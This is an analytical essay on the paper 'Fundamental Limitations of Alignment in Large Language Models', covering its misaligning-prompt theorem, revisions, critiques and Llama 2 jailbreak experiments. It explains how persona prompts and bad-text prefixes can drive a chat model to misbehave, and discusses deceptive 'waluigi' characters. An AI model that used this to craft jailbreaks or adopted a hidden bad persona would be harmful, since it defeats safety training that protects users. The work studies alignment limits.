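# Criticism and reception of "Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" by Yotam Wolf and colleagues

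## What the paper proves and how it changed before ICML 2024

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) is a theoretical paper on the safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and Amnon Shashua of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wrote it with Yoav Levine of AI21 Labs. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text and produces its answers by sampling from those probabilities. It learns them from huge collections of human writing, which contain plenty of abuse, falsehood and bad advice. Developers therefore train the model further to make it useful and harmless, a process called alignment. One leading method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the ones people prefer.

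By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT users were trading jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. Many worked by telling the model to play a malicious character. Wolf and his co-authors offered a mathematical explanation that applied beyond ChatGPT. They concluded that if alignment makes a bad behavior rare without removing it altogether, some prompt will bring it back, however rare it has become, and so the model "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks".

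The proof is short and uses only elementary probability. Nearly everything that matters goes in with the definitions.

### Scores and components

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in the revised *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB). It assumes that, for a given behavior such as politeness, every sentence has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The same sentence can score well on one behavior and badly on another. For example, a courteous suggestion that somebody give up trying to quit smoking is polite but unhelpful. Wolf and colleagues note that this scoring matches what experimenters already do. Ethan Perez and colleagues, for instance, had collected 500 positive and negative examples for each of more than 100 behaviors.

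A model's score is the average score of the sentences it produces. For a model with distribution P, B(s) is the average score of the next sentence after a prompt s. In these terms, alignment means raising the average, and an attacker wants a prompt that lowers it.

Next comes the mixture assumption. Let P be the model's distribution over whole texts before anyone has prompted it. Wolf and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of two other distributions:

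P = αP− + (1 − α)P+

P− is the ill-behaved component, P+ is the well-behaved one, and alpha (α) is the initial weight of P−. It is as if a heavily biased coin picked one of two writers, who then wrote the entire text. Because the coin is tossed once per text, not once per sentence, a reader can start to guess from the first few sentences which writer is at work. After good alignment training α may be tiny, but the theorem needs it to be above zero.

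Wolf and colleagues expect such a split because a model learns from many sources, some toxic and some polite. One can therefore treat its distribution as a sum with one term per source, sort the terms into a bad group and a good group, and add up each group. As they acknowledge, any distribution can be split in two, and one part will always score at least as badly as the whole. Two further requirements make the theorem non-trivial.

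Gamma (γ) is a negative number, no lower than −1. The ill-behaved component, P−, must have an average score of γ or lower, whatever prompt comes first.

Beta (β) measures how easily one can tell the components P− and P+ apart, which Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability. They define it with the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give to an outcome. P− is β-distinguishable from P+ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P−, including none, the KL divergence between P− and P+ for the next sentence is above β when averaged over the drawn texts. Each further sentence from P− must therefore provide, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence that the text came from P−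 rather than P+.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose a model's distribution splits in this way for some positive α and β and some γ. Theorem 1 (numbered 3.1 in the final version) then holds: for any ε above zero, however small, there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural ones. The authors call a model for which such prompts exist prompt-misalignable.

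The proof begins with Bayes' rule. After a prompt s the model is still a mixture of P− and P+, but the weights have moved. Before the prompt, the odds in favor of P− were α to 1 − α. After it they are

α/(1 − α) × P−(s)/P+(s)

A text that is far more probable under P− than under P+ is evidence that P− generated it, and the model's conditional probabilities shift toward P− to the same degree. An attacker therefore needs a text s for which the ratio P−(s)/P+(s) is large enough to outweigh the tiny α that multiplies it.

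Such texts exist because of β. When n sentences are drawn from P−, the chain rule of probability makes the log of the ratio a sum of n terms, one for each sentence. The average of each term is a KL divergence that the definition requires to be above β, so the sum averages more than nβ. At least one text of n sentences must reach that average, and its log ratio is therefore above nβ. That text is more than e^(nβ) times as likely under P− as under P+. Loosely, each sentence typical of P− multiplies the weight of P− relative to P+ by about e^β.

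The last step is to show that the model's behavior follows the weights. Let w be the weight that P+ keeps after the prompt. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the model's average can differ from that of P− by at most 2w, and w is at most (1 − α)/α × e^(−nβ), which becomes arbitrarily small as sentences are added. P− averages γ or worse after any prompt, so with enough sentences the model's average falls below γ + ε. (The bound contains log 4 because Wolf and colleagues push the ratio of P+(s) to P−(s) below αε/4. A tighter choice would give log 2 and shorten the required prompt by a fraction of a sentence.) The argument adapts one that Wies, Levine and Shashua had used for in-context learning, the way a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

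If log 1/α = 20, which makes α about two in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.7 sentences. The paper's experiments on Llama 2 models suggest values of roughly this size. The odds against P− start at about 485 million to one. Each sentence divides them by e^5, about 148, so they fall to 3.3 million to one after the first, 22,000 to one after the second and 148 to one after the third. They are even after four sentences and 148 to one in favor of P− after five.

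If a training method made α a million times smaller, which would be an impressive result, the bound would rise by log(1,000,000)/5, or about 2.8 sentences. The bound depends only on the logarithm of α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, so an attacker can offset even that reduction with a few more lines of text. This makes the theorem look discouraging for anyone who hopes to make bad behavior rare enough to ignore.

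The bound is much more sensitive to β. With β at 0.1 and the other values unchanged, it is about 237 sentences instead of 4.7, and the mathematics doesn't determine β for a real model. A safer-looking model can also be easier to attack. Suppose training raises log 1/α from 20 to 30, making the ill-behaved component about 22,000 times rarer, but also doubles β to 10. The bound then falls from 4.7 sentences to 3.4. In the 2023 text, Wolf and colleagues conjectured that RLHF does something like this, because it makes undesired sentences less likely while teaching the model to distinguish them more sharply from desired ones. They never proved the conjecture, and in the final version they report preliminary indications and leave the matter to later work.

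The proof shows only that a prompt that works exists among the texts P− can produce, and a real attacker has no access to P−. An appendix to the final version brings the result somewhat closer to practice by showing that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P− will work. This needs a further quantity, sigma (σ), which limits how much the log ratio varies from text to text. The log ratio's variance over n sentences must stay below nσ². For a success rate of 1 − δ, the prompt must be longer than both twice the length in Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. In the example above, with σ equal to 0.35β and a success rate of 90 percent, that comes to ten sentences.

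### Aligning prompts, conversations and best-of-n

Three more theorems cover cases the basic result leaves out. If a developer puts an aligning prompt (a fixed text meant to encourage good behavior) before the user's text, a misaligning prompt still exists, but the length that guarantees it will work grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt. In a conversation, the user can still misalign the model but needs more text in total, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the context and moves weight back toward P+. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the best score, does not guarantee alignment either.

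The results on aligning prompts and conversations require extra assumptions. One is the limit σ on variation. Another is a stronger form of distinguishability, which requires the components to stay distinguishable after any text that ends with a badly behaved sentence.

### From the April 2023 text to the final version

Many early readers of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, saw the version dated 21 April 2023, which is headed "Preprint. Under review." Its four authors thank Oshri Avnery for conversations and comments. The final version, dated 3 June 2024, adds Avnery as third author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper for its meeting in Vienna on 21–27 July 2024. It appears on pages 53079–53112 of volume 235 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research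 (PMLR). The proceedings do not include reviews or scores, so they do not show what prompted the revisions.

Wolf and colleagues revised the paper substantially before ICML 2024. The April 2023 version introduced its main result with an "informal theorem" that if a model has a nonzero probability of bad behavior, then there is a prompt after which it "will exhibit negative behavior with probability 1". The formal theorem in the same document is weaker. It guarantees only that a prompt can bring the model's average score close to γ, which can be any negative number down to −1. If γ is −0.2, for example, a model that produces a sentence scoring −1 in 60 percent of cases and a well-behaved one scoring +1 in the other 40 percent has exactly that average. Even when γ is −1, the theorem guarantees only an average arbitrarily close to −1. The final version's list of results omits the informal theorem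 and instead states that a model which meets the main assumption is not safe against adversarial prompts. However, both versions give as their "key finding" the looser claim that a model scoring close to +1 can still have a prompt that takes it very close to −1, which follows only where γ is itself close to −1.

The final version made the bound on prompt length usable by stating the full formula with its constants. The 2023 theorem gives the length only as O(log 1/ε, log 1/α, 1/β), so readers have to find in the proof how the three quantities combine. That expression alone isn't enough to calculate the example above.

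The change to distinguishability is more interesting mathematically. The 2023 version required the KL divergence between the components to stay above β after every possible prompt. A single prompt that breaks off in the middle of a famous quotation is enough to violate this condition. A polite writer and a rude one would both finish the quotation in the same words, so the divergence for the next sentence is close to zero. The final version requires only that the divergence exceed β on average over texts drawn from P−. The proof of Theorem 1 never needed more, because it sums exactly those averages. A footnote also lets the divergence shrink toward zero as the text gets longer, but no faster than a power law.

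Wolf and colleagues made a similar repair to the results on conversations. The early version assumes a constant c that limits the log ratio between the components for every sentence after every prefix. The final version replaces this assumption with the limit σ on the variance. This weakens the theorems on aligning prompts and conversations, which now hold with high probability rather than with certainty. The change seems worthwhile, because two distributions over natural language will almost surely differ wildly on some sentence.

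Two groups of results dropped off the list before ICML 2024, one on personas and one on recovery from misalignment. The 2023 text splits the model into many components, each a different blend of behaviors, and proves that a prompt can make any sufficiently distinctive one dominant. This takes a stronger condition than the two-component case, because the same prompt has to raise one persona above all the others at once. A corollary is that if a model has learned an unpleasant persona very distinctly, calling it up can take a shorter prompt than calling up bad behavior in general. Wolf and colleagues used this to explain role-playing jailbreaks. The recovery result is that once a prompt has misaligned a model, the model's average score stays below γ/2 until the conversation has added an amount of text on the order of that prompt's length.

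In the early list of results, under "Conversation length guardrail", Wolf and colleagues also claim that aligning a model and limiting the length of interactions can avoid undesired behavior. Theorem 1 does not establish this, because it gives a length at which a misaligning prompt certainly exists, and shorter ones may exist too. Later in the same text, they correctly say that a better-aligned model allows longer interactions before such a prompt is guaranteed to exist. The entry is missing from the 2024 list.

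The final version adds the theorem on best-of-n sampling, experiments on Llama models, and an appendix on limitations. One limitation listed there is that the guarantees cover only the next sentence the model produces, so a long answer would need its own scoring function. Wolf and colleagues also restricted their results to frozen models, whose weights and internal computation stay fixed during use, so that only the prompt can change the output. This excludes representation engineering, which steers a model by adding vectors to its internal computations while it runs. Researchers were experimenting with this method by 2024, and Wolf and colleagues call it promising but still at an early stage.

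In the April 2023 abstract, Wolf and colleagues claim without qualification to prove that misaligning prompts exist for any behavior of finite probability. In the ICML abstract, they claim to prove this "within the limits of this framework", which restricts the claim to models that satisfy certain assumptions. They had never proved more than that. The next sentence still concludes, without that qualification, that no alignment process is safe if it merely attenuates a behavior. They also softened their claim about RLHF. The early abstract says it may "increase" a model's proneness to bad prompts, while the later one says it may "make the LLM prone" to them, which no longer implies that training leaves the model worse off than before. Both versions present the ChatGPT jailbreaks, which use malicious personas, as a large-scale experimental demonstration of "this theoretical result". In 2023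 that sentence directly followed the result about personas, which the 2024 abstract omits.

In the revision, Wolf and colleagues relaxed the matching requirement on β but kept the assumption that the ill-behaved component must average γ or worse after every prompt, even a long, friendly one containing only good behavior. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this assumption only for the one prompt it constructs.

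## Whether the mixture and distinguishability assumptions fit real models

The requirement that P− stay bad after every prompt is easy to misread. In an online discussion of the paper's early version, a reader proposed a counterexample to Theorem 1, the result that some prompt brings the model's average score arbitrarily close to γ. The hypothetical model produces sentence A 80 percent of the time, whatever the prompt. The other 20 percent of the time, it produces C if there is no prompt and B if there is one. A and B score +1, and C scores −1.

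The reader split this model into two components, with α set to 0.2. P+ always produces A, while P− produces C with no prompt and B after any prompt. The components never produce the same sentence, so the KL divergence between them is infinite and β can be any number. The reader set γ to −1 because P− scores −1 with no prompt. Theorem 1 would then imply that some prompt brings the model's average close to −1. No such prompt exists, because the average is 0.6 with no prompt and +1 after any prompt.

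Another reader found that the critic had misread the definition. It limits the supremum of P−'s average score over all prompts, which is the best behavior any prompt can get out of P−. In the example, P− scores +1 once there is a prompt, so no negative γ satisfies the definition. The critic had read the supremum as an infimum, the worst behavior, and had expected the paper to assume only that some prompt makes P− behave badly. The critic withdrew the counterexample but still found the theorem uninformative.

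The example has a second flaw, which leads to a more lasting objection. If one writer produced only A and another produced C followed by endless B, no text would contain both A and B, yet the imagined model produces A and then B with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. The proposed split therefore works for the next sentence but not for whole texts, and Wolf and colleagues stress in an appendix to the final version that the mixture assumption is about whole texts.

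### Two models that are bad 1 percent of the time

A third participant in the discussion argued that the theorem depends mainly on the mixture assumption, and illustrated this with a model that ignores its prompt. Two simple models show why the assumption matters. Model A ignores all earlier text and makes each sentence bad with probability 1 percent. Model B makes one random choice at the start, producing only bad sentences with probability 1 percent and only good ones otherwise.

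If bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, both models average 0.98 before any prompt, and nobody could tell them apart from their first sentences. After a prompt of one bad sentence, Model A still averages 0.98, but Model B averages −1.

Theorem 1 applies to Model B, with α equal to 0.01. It does not apply to Model A, as the case γ = −1 shows. P− must then average −1, and because no sentence can score below −1, it must produce a bad sentence every time. It therefore gives a run of n bad sentences a probability of 1. The whole model contains P− with weight α, so it must give that run a probability of at least α, however long the run is. In Model A the probability is 0.01^n, which is one in ten billion for five sentences and eventually drops below any positive α.

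Milder values of γ don't solve the theorem's problem. Since P(s) is at least αP−(s) for every text s, the ratio P−(s)/P(s) never exceeds 1/α. The KL divergence between P− and the whole model is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it can't exceed log 1/α, however long the text is. But a component with a negative average must produce bad sentences more than half the time, and Model A produces them 1 percent of the time. Each sentence therefore adds at least 1.6 to the divergence. If log 1/α is 20, the total passes the limit at the thirteenth sentence, and a smaller α only postpones this. A genuine component can't keep differing from the model by a fixed amount per sentence, because after enough text from that component, the model's output has to start matching it.

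Real language models are not like Model A, because they respond to their prompts. They may not be like Model B either. A model might switch characters mid-text, as a novelist does when the hero answers the villain. Suppose that before each new sentence a bad character turns good with probability 10 percent and a good one turns bad with probability 1 percent. Long runs of bad sentences again become arbitrarily improbable, so there is no component with γ = −1. Yet a single bad sentence in the prompt lowers the average score of the next one to −0.8. The theorem at γ = −1 does not cover this model, which is still very easy to misalign. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for prompts to misalign a model but not necessary, so showing that a model violates them does not show that it is safe.

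The proof also needs evidence to accumulate over the prompt, with each sentence typical of P− multiplying the odds in favor of P− by about e^β. If training makes a model give little weight to hostile text from a user, a longer prompt may work no better than a short one.

### Characters and the Waluigi effect

Wolf and colleagues had reasons to expect persistent characters. They cite Jacob Andreas, who in 2022 presented evidence that language models infer behaviors from a prompt and that these affect the text they generate. They also cite Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo describes a model as a superposition of simulated characters whose weights change in a "roughly-bayesian way" as the prompt comes in. Nardo borrows names from Nintendo games, calling the well-behaved character that a developer wants a "luigi" and its rebellious opposite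 a "waluigi". A chatbot whose prompt says that it hates croissants might be sincere, or it might be a secret croissant lover pretending to hate them.

Nardo conjectures that waluigis are attractors, meaning that once a model starts behaving as a waluigi, it does not stop. A character who secretly loves croissants (the waluigi) can pretend to hate them, but one who sincerely hates them (the luigi) would never claim to love them. A single declaration of love for croissants therefore rules out the luigi, while no amount of good behavior rules out the waluigi. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* cites as evidence conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again.

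In an exact Bayesian mixture, though, the slide is not inevitable. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. The chance that a B ever appears is one half, the waluigi's starting weight. By the same reasoning, if P− starts with a weight of two in a billion, a model continuing its own text has a two-in-a-billion chance of being in the bad component, so the misbehavior in Theorem 1 depends on someone supplying the bad text.

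If the model in this example can use only the last ten sentences, the odds against the waluigi never rise above 1,024 to one. The chance of a B then never falls below 1 in 2,050 while the model is writing As, so a B will eventually appear. If the waluigi writes only B after that, the model will keep writing B. Such a model is no longer an exact mixture over whole texts, and in this example that makes it less safe.

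Nardo's waluigi also does not meet the definition of P−, because it behaves well while it is pretending. Theorem 1 captures the idea that a prompt can shift weight between characters, but not the deception on which much of Nardo's argument depends.

### The defense that every model is a mixture

Wolf and colleagues mainly answer that any model can be split by training source. This is true, but it doesn't meet the objection, because a model may have no decomposition in which one component is persistently bad. Model A, for example, can be split into P−, the texts that open with a bad sentence, and P+, those that open with a good one, with α at 0.01. P− scores −1 on the first sentence and 0.98 on every later one. The two components are perfectly distinguishable on the first sentence and identical afterwards.

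The appeal to training sources makes such a component more plausible but doesn't establish that it exists. A toxic forum is a natural candidate for P−, but its members presumably also write harmless posts, such as restaurant recommendations and computer advice. Even if the training data did fit the assumption, the model might not. Developers train a network to predict the next word from the words before it, and RLHF then changes those predictions. The result need not remain a weighted sum of the original sources with less weight on the bad ones.

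Wolf and colleagues also recorded the internal representations, long lists of numbers, that models from the LLaMA family had computed by the end of each of many good and bad statements. A classifier trained on these representations separated the good statements from the bad with an average accuracy of about 95 percent across 100 behaviors. From this separation they construct an approximate good part and bad part of the model's output. However, they split the probabilities of the next word after a given prompt, and Theorem 1 requires a split of whole texts. The classifier's accuracy is good evidence that the network represents the difference between a kind statement and a cruel one, but not that it keeps producing one kind once it has started.

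Wolf and colleagues have a stronger answer on distinguishability. Their result still holds if the divergence between P− and P+ shrinks as the prompt grows, provided that after n sentences it is still above β/n^η for some η below 1. The total evidence then grows roughly as βn^(1−η), without limit, so a long enough prompt still works, though the required length may be much greater. In the earlier example with β at 5, setting η to one half raises the bound from 4.7 sentences to about 22. With β at 0.1, the bound rises from 237 sentences to about 56,000, the length of several novels.

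The proof fails if the divergence per sentence shrinks so fast that its total stays finite. For example, a divergence that starts at 5 and halves with each sentence adds up to only 10, which cannot overcome a log 1/α of 20. The relaxation also leaves γ unchanged, so P− must still produce bad behavior after every prompt.

### The experiments on Llama 2

The main experiments used Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023 after training it with RLHF. There is no natural way to extract P− from such a model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the model on statements that display a bad behavior. They did this for the behaviors "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", using 450 of the 500 statements that Perez and colleagues had collected for each. They acknowledge that the stand-in is not a true component of the model, but argue that it should resemble one if the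 model's original training data contained similar text.

To estimate β, they used the unmodified chat model as P+. They sampled bad text from the stand-in, prompted both models with it, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the next eight tokens (words or pieces of words). For agreeableness, the KL divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 as the prompt grew, which suggests a β of 20. For anti-immigration, it was roughly half as large. When they put neutral text first, the divergence was lower until a bad sentence appeared, then rose to about 20. This supports their use of a bad sentence as a trigger in the theorems about aligning prompts and conversations.

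They then tried to misalign the chat model. They sampled ten prompts of at least ten sentences from a stand-in, generated 32 responses after each sentence, and classified every response by hand according to its first sentence. The divergence between the stand-in and the chat model fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences and then approached zero. The fitted line gave a value of about 3 for (log 1/α)/β, the number of sentences after which the theory predicts misalignment. The chat model became misaligned at about that length, and an aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

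A few sentences of the right bad text could make a 2023 chat model behave badly, which is useful to know, but the result is much weaker as a test of the mixture assumption. A model whose output probabilities nearly match those of a badly behaved model will also behave badly, whatever the reason for the match. The line reaches zero and the responses turn bad, both at about three sentences, but these are largely two measurements of the same event. Any model that tends to imitate the text it is given could produce both.

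The fitted numbers also conflict with the limit that rules out Model A. For a genuine component, the divergences from the whole model, added up sentence by sentence, cannot exceed log 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α from the height at which the line starts, and report values between 18 and 30. A line that starts at 18 and reaches zero after three sentences has values of 18, 12 and 6, which add up to 36, twice the estimated limit. Either the stand-in is not a component, as they caution, or its weight is at most the square of the fitted α. They describe the fitted values as approximations, and this conflict suggests the approximation is poor.

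Another difficulty, shown in an appendix, is that the two experiments used differently trained stand-ins. To estimate β, the authors separated the training statements with a period and a line break. For the attack, they used the markers that Llama 2's chat format puts around a user's message. The chat model resisted the plainly separated text, which is why they could use the model as P+, but it did not resist the text with chat markers.

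The model seems to have discounted parts of its prompt, since similar hostile statements had very different effects depending on how the experimenters presented them. Theorem 1 still holds, because it needs only one kind of prompt that works. But the stand-in that the chat model resisted can hardly be a component of that model, because a divergence of 20 per sentence, if it lasted for ten sentences, would require log 1/α to be at least 200. The β of 20 also cannot be combined with the three-sentence result, because they concern different stand-ins. All of these figures come from one 2023 model, and the theorem provides no way to apply them to newer ones.

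### Whether RLHF makes bad behavior easier to reach

The April 2023 version lists "RLHF can make things worse" among its results. Under the accompanying informal theorem, a sharper distinction between good and bad behavior shortens the prompt an attacker needs, but the theorem does not show that RLHF sharpens the distinction. Nardo had made a related argument in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information and reversing them takes very little, so training that specifies a good character also supplies most of the information needed to specify its opposite.

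The evidence for the conjecture that RLHF lowers α while raising β comes from the final version of the paper, where Wolf and colleagues repeated the attack on a Llama 2 13B model without chat training. For both behaviors, the fitted β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value.

That comparison changes the prompt format as well as the model, because the attack on the untuned model used plain separators and the attack on the chat model used chat markers. The fitting method is also a problem. It takes β from the slope of the falling divergence, and a divergence cannot go below zero. The untuned model starts out closer to the bad stand-in, so its divergence has less room to fall and will tend to show a gentler slope even if RLHF has not sharpened the distinction.

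The responses themselves show little sign that RLHF made this model easier to misalign. After one bad sentence, the untuned model was producing bad responses, while the chat model still produced only good ones. Wolf and colleagues describe the untuned model's decline as smoother rather than necessarily slower. They also suggest their conjecture may explain why Perez and colleagues found that certain undesired behaviors increased with more RLHF. But Perez and colleagues observed this without adversarial attacks, and in that setting a lower α should make bad behavior rarer.

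## Whether the theorem says more than that bad outputs have nonzero probability

In the ICML abstract, Wolf and colleagues apply their result to "any behavior that has a finite probability", where finite means above zero. Ordinary language models meet that condition for every behavior. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of those powers. A power of e is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text has a nonzero probability too, a property known as full support. These probabilities can be very small. For example, if each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole answer has a probability of 10^−600.

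Training can lower the probability of a bad output but can't make it zero. Alignment methods that work by training therefore reduce bad behavior without removing it, and the abstract's criticism seems to apply to all of them. But a theorem whose condition every model meets assumes very little, so it may not establish much.

Some outputs do have exactly zero probability when developers restrict how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a set share of the total probability, such as 90 percent, and discards the rest. Either method can stop a rare behavior from ever appearing without a prompt. They give little protection against the misaligning prompts in Theorem 1, because the user types the prompt and the model doesn't have to sample it. However unlikely the prompt was, the model still computes probabilities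 for what follows. Wolf and colleagues remark that their prompts also work under greedy and nucleus sampling, since the whole model converges to the ill-behaved component.

### Why full support is not enough

Model A ignores its prompt and is bad 1 percent of the time. It can still have full support, so the abstract's condition is not sufficient by itself. What goes wrong if one tries to build an ill-behaved component P− for Model A from full support alone?

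Let P− consist of all texts whose first n sentences are bad. These texts have positive probability, so P− has positive weight α = 0.01^n. Each bad sentence an attacker enters multiplies the odds in favor of P− by about 100, but the odds start at about one in 100^n, so after n − 1 sentences they are still 99 to 1 against. The nth bad sentence confirms that the text belongs to P−, but from that point P− behaves no worse than the rest of the model. Increasing n doesn't help the attacker, because α shrinks by the same factor by which the extra bad sentences raise the odds.

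Theorem 1 assumes that the model has a component whose weight stays fixed however long its bad behavior lasts. This condition is much stronger than bad outputs having nonzero probability, and it makes the theorem narrower than the abstract suggests. Nonzero probability also doesn't separate unsafe models from safe ones. Model A is bad in 1 percent of its sentences but immune to prompting, while a model with a persistent bad component of weight two in a billion is not immune.

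In the paper's discussion section, Wolf and colleagues say they have shown that "any realistic alignment process on frozen LLMs can be reversed" by a prompt or a conversation. In their conference slides, they say that frozen language models can always be misaligned via prompts. Full support implies that any realistic alignment process leaves some bad behavior behind, but not that this behavior forms a persistent component.

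### The 2026 exchange on LessWrong

In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, posted on LessWrong on 16 February 2026, Jérémy Andréoletti argued that models have failed to absorb even the simple rule against helping people cause serious harm, since easy tricks keep getting past it. One commenter replied that the paper by Wolf and colleagues had been "solid mathematical proof" for a couple of years that jailbreaking cannot be fixed, only made harder. The commenter said that the right prompt could raise a behavior's probability from 0.000001 percent to 99.999999 percent, and that if a model has learned how to make napalm and has any chance of outputting the instructions, some wording will make it do so reliably.

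Another commenter called the result "a silly proof" that had nothing to do with jailbreaking, arguing that if a model has produced an output once, it can of course be made to produce it again. The commenter was unsure of the paper's exact assumptions, but thought that one would first have to sample the string from an empty prompt, and that this wouldn't produce anything interesting.

The proof draws the prompt from P−, not from the model, so nobody needs to have seen the model produce any of it. The prompt also need not contain the behavior the attacker hopes to see next. Running the model again from an empty prompt, with fresh random choices, would produce the bad behavior at the same tiny rate as before, whereas the theorem is about raising that rate.

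The critic's picture still has some merit. In an exact mixture, the model writes texts from P− at the rate α. If log 1/α is 20, it would take about 485 million samples on average to get one. Feeding the opening sentences of that text back in would very probably misalign the model. So one can fairly describe the existence claim as the claim that a model which very occasionally goes bad and stays bad will be bad if you start it in the middle of such a text.

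Theorem 1 concerns the average score of the next sentence and does not guarantee any particular sentence. A model asked for a napalm recipe could satisfy it by being abusive to the user without giving the recipe. One could instead define the behavior as "gives napalm instructions", scoring −1 for sentences that do and +1 for those that don't. But then more than half of the sentences P− produces after any prompt would have to give such instructions, even if the prompt were a question about train times. The assumptions therefore fit a persistent trait like rudeness far better than a single harmful disclosure, which is what many jailbreakers want.

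### What an average near gamma guarantees

The commenter who had called the paper solid proof later reread it and retracted the claim that the probability of a bad output can rise arbitrarily close to 1, saying they had misremembered. They did not retract the observation that, in practice, prompts can usually raise the probability high enough for a jailbreak to work.

The retraction was correct, because the theorem brings the average score close to γ, which means near-certain bad behavior only when γ is −1. In the earlier example, where γ is −0.2, the model still behaves well 40 percent of the time.

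If P− is itself a softmax model, like the fine-tuned stand-in in the Llama 2 experiments, it also has full support. It gives some probability to good sentences after every prompt, so its γ can never be exactly −1. A true component could avoid this if only P+ gave probability to good sentences, but there is no particular reason to expect such a clean division in a real network.

For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues derive a curve that bounds the model's average score as the prompt grows. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, because the curve is the weight that P+ can still have and so falls toward 0, not toward γ. With log 1/α at 20 and β at 5, it falls to one half after four sentences and below 0.01 after five. A model that is good and bad equally often has an average of 0. In the experiment, the misaligned Llama 2 chat model still produced both bad responses and responses that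 tried to avoid the bad behavior.

The difference matters most when a developer filters the answers. According to Theorem 4, a model under best-of-n sampling remains prompt-misalignable at the same γ, with only (log n)/β added to the prompt length. This is correct when γ is −1, and rather striking. With β at 5, an attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences if the developer chooses the best of 1,000 answers. For other values of γ, the theorem fails as stated. Suppose P− makes each sentence bad with probability 60 percent, whatever came before, and P+ does so with probability 1 percent. The theorem's conditions hold with γ at −0.2. But no prompt can push the chance of a bad answer above 60 percent, so the chance that ten independent answers are all bad is at most 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. The best of ten therefore has an average score of about 0.99 or higher after any prompt, far above −0.2.

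The remark about greedy decoding has the same weakness. If P− puts its 40 percent of good behavior on one stock refusal and spreads the other 60 percent over a hundred insults with different first words, greedy decoding will always choose the refusal, even after the model has converged to P−.

### How much of the conclusion is in the assumptions

In an earlier online discussion, a reader of the April 2023 version called the theorem a basic and unsurprising result of learning theory, though one that formalized the Waluigi argument. This complaint is more serious than the charge of replay, because a careful reading of the proof does not refute it.

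In fact the existence of a misaligning prompt follows from even less than Wolf and colleagues assume. The limit that ruled out Model A is enough: the divergences of P− from the whole model add up to at most log 1/α. Spread over n sentences, that leaves at least one point where the average divergence is no more than (log 1/α)/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. At that point the model is predicting almost exactly what P− predicts, and by assumption P− is bad after every prompt. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, turns this into a bound: some prompt of at most

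2(log 1/α)/ε²

sentences brings the model's average below γ + ε.

β does not appear anywhere in this argument. If P− and P+ differ, a text from P− provides evidence that shifts the weights. If they stop differing, then P+ is behaving badly too and the attacker has no need to shift anything. The argument therefore also covers components whose divergence dies away too quickly for the proof of Theorem 1. Once one grants a persistently bad component of positive weight, a misaligning prompt exists, and distinguishability has nothing to do with whether it does.

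Distinguishability makes the prompt short. With log 1/α at 20 and ε at 0.1, the bound without β is 4,000 sentences, about the length of a novel. With β at 5, Theorem 1 lowers it to 4.7 sentences. Both bounds grow only with the logarithm of 1/α, which is the part of the result that isn't obvious from the assumptions. If bad behavior becomes a million times rarer, someone who relies on repeated sampling must wait a million times longer, while someone with the right prompt only has to add a few sentences.

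The headline claim that misaligning prompts exist seems to me trivial, but the formula for their length does not. The formula is also the part that experiments could refute. A good test would compare several models whose α differs by known factors and check whether the length of the shortest misaligning prompt drawn from P− grows with log(1/α). The Llama 2 experiments don't make this comparison.

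### Existence and the cost of finding a prompt

The LessWrong critic's comparison with cryptography is a better argument than the one about replay. Cryptographic systems also have adversarial inputs, usually the correct password or signing key, but nobody concludes that these systems can't be defended. Their security depends on how hard those inputs are to find, and defenders can often make that very hard.

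The misaligning prompt that Theorem 1 guarantees may be easy to find or as hard to guess as a good password. Suppose P− writes one fixed, endless sequence of insults, each picked in advance at random from a list of a million, and would also answer any other text with an insult. P+ ignores its prompt and writes an insult 1 percent of the time, picked at random from the same list. P− has a weight of 10^−30. All the conditions hold, with γ at −1 and β at about 18, and the theorem guarantees a misaligning prompt of about four sentences. That prompt is the first four insults of the secret sequence, one of 10^24 possible sequences. A single wrong insult rules out P− completely. An attacker who saw only the model's replies and tried a billion prompts a second would need about 30 million years to try them all.

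Wolf and colleagues respond that their proofs construct the prompt with "an empirically practical method", and that their experiments show such prompts to be computationally tractable despite how specific they are. The method is to sample text from P−. In the password example, anybody who can do that already has the password. In the experiments, Wolf and colleagues could fine-tune a stand-in for P− because Meta had released Llama 2's weights. The stand-in was rough but it worked, which suggests that an attacker does not need the exact component, though the theorem does not imply this.

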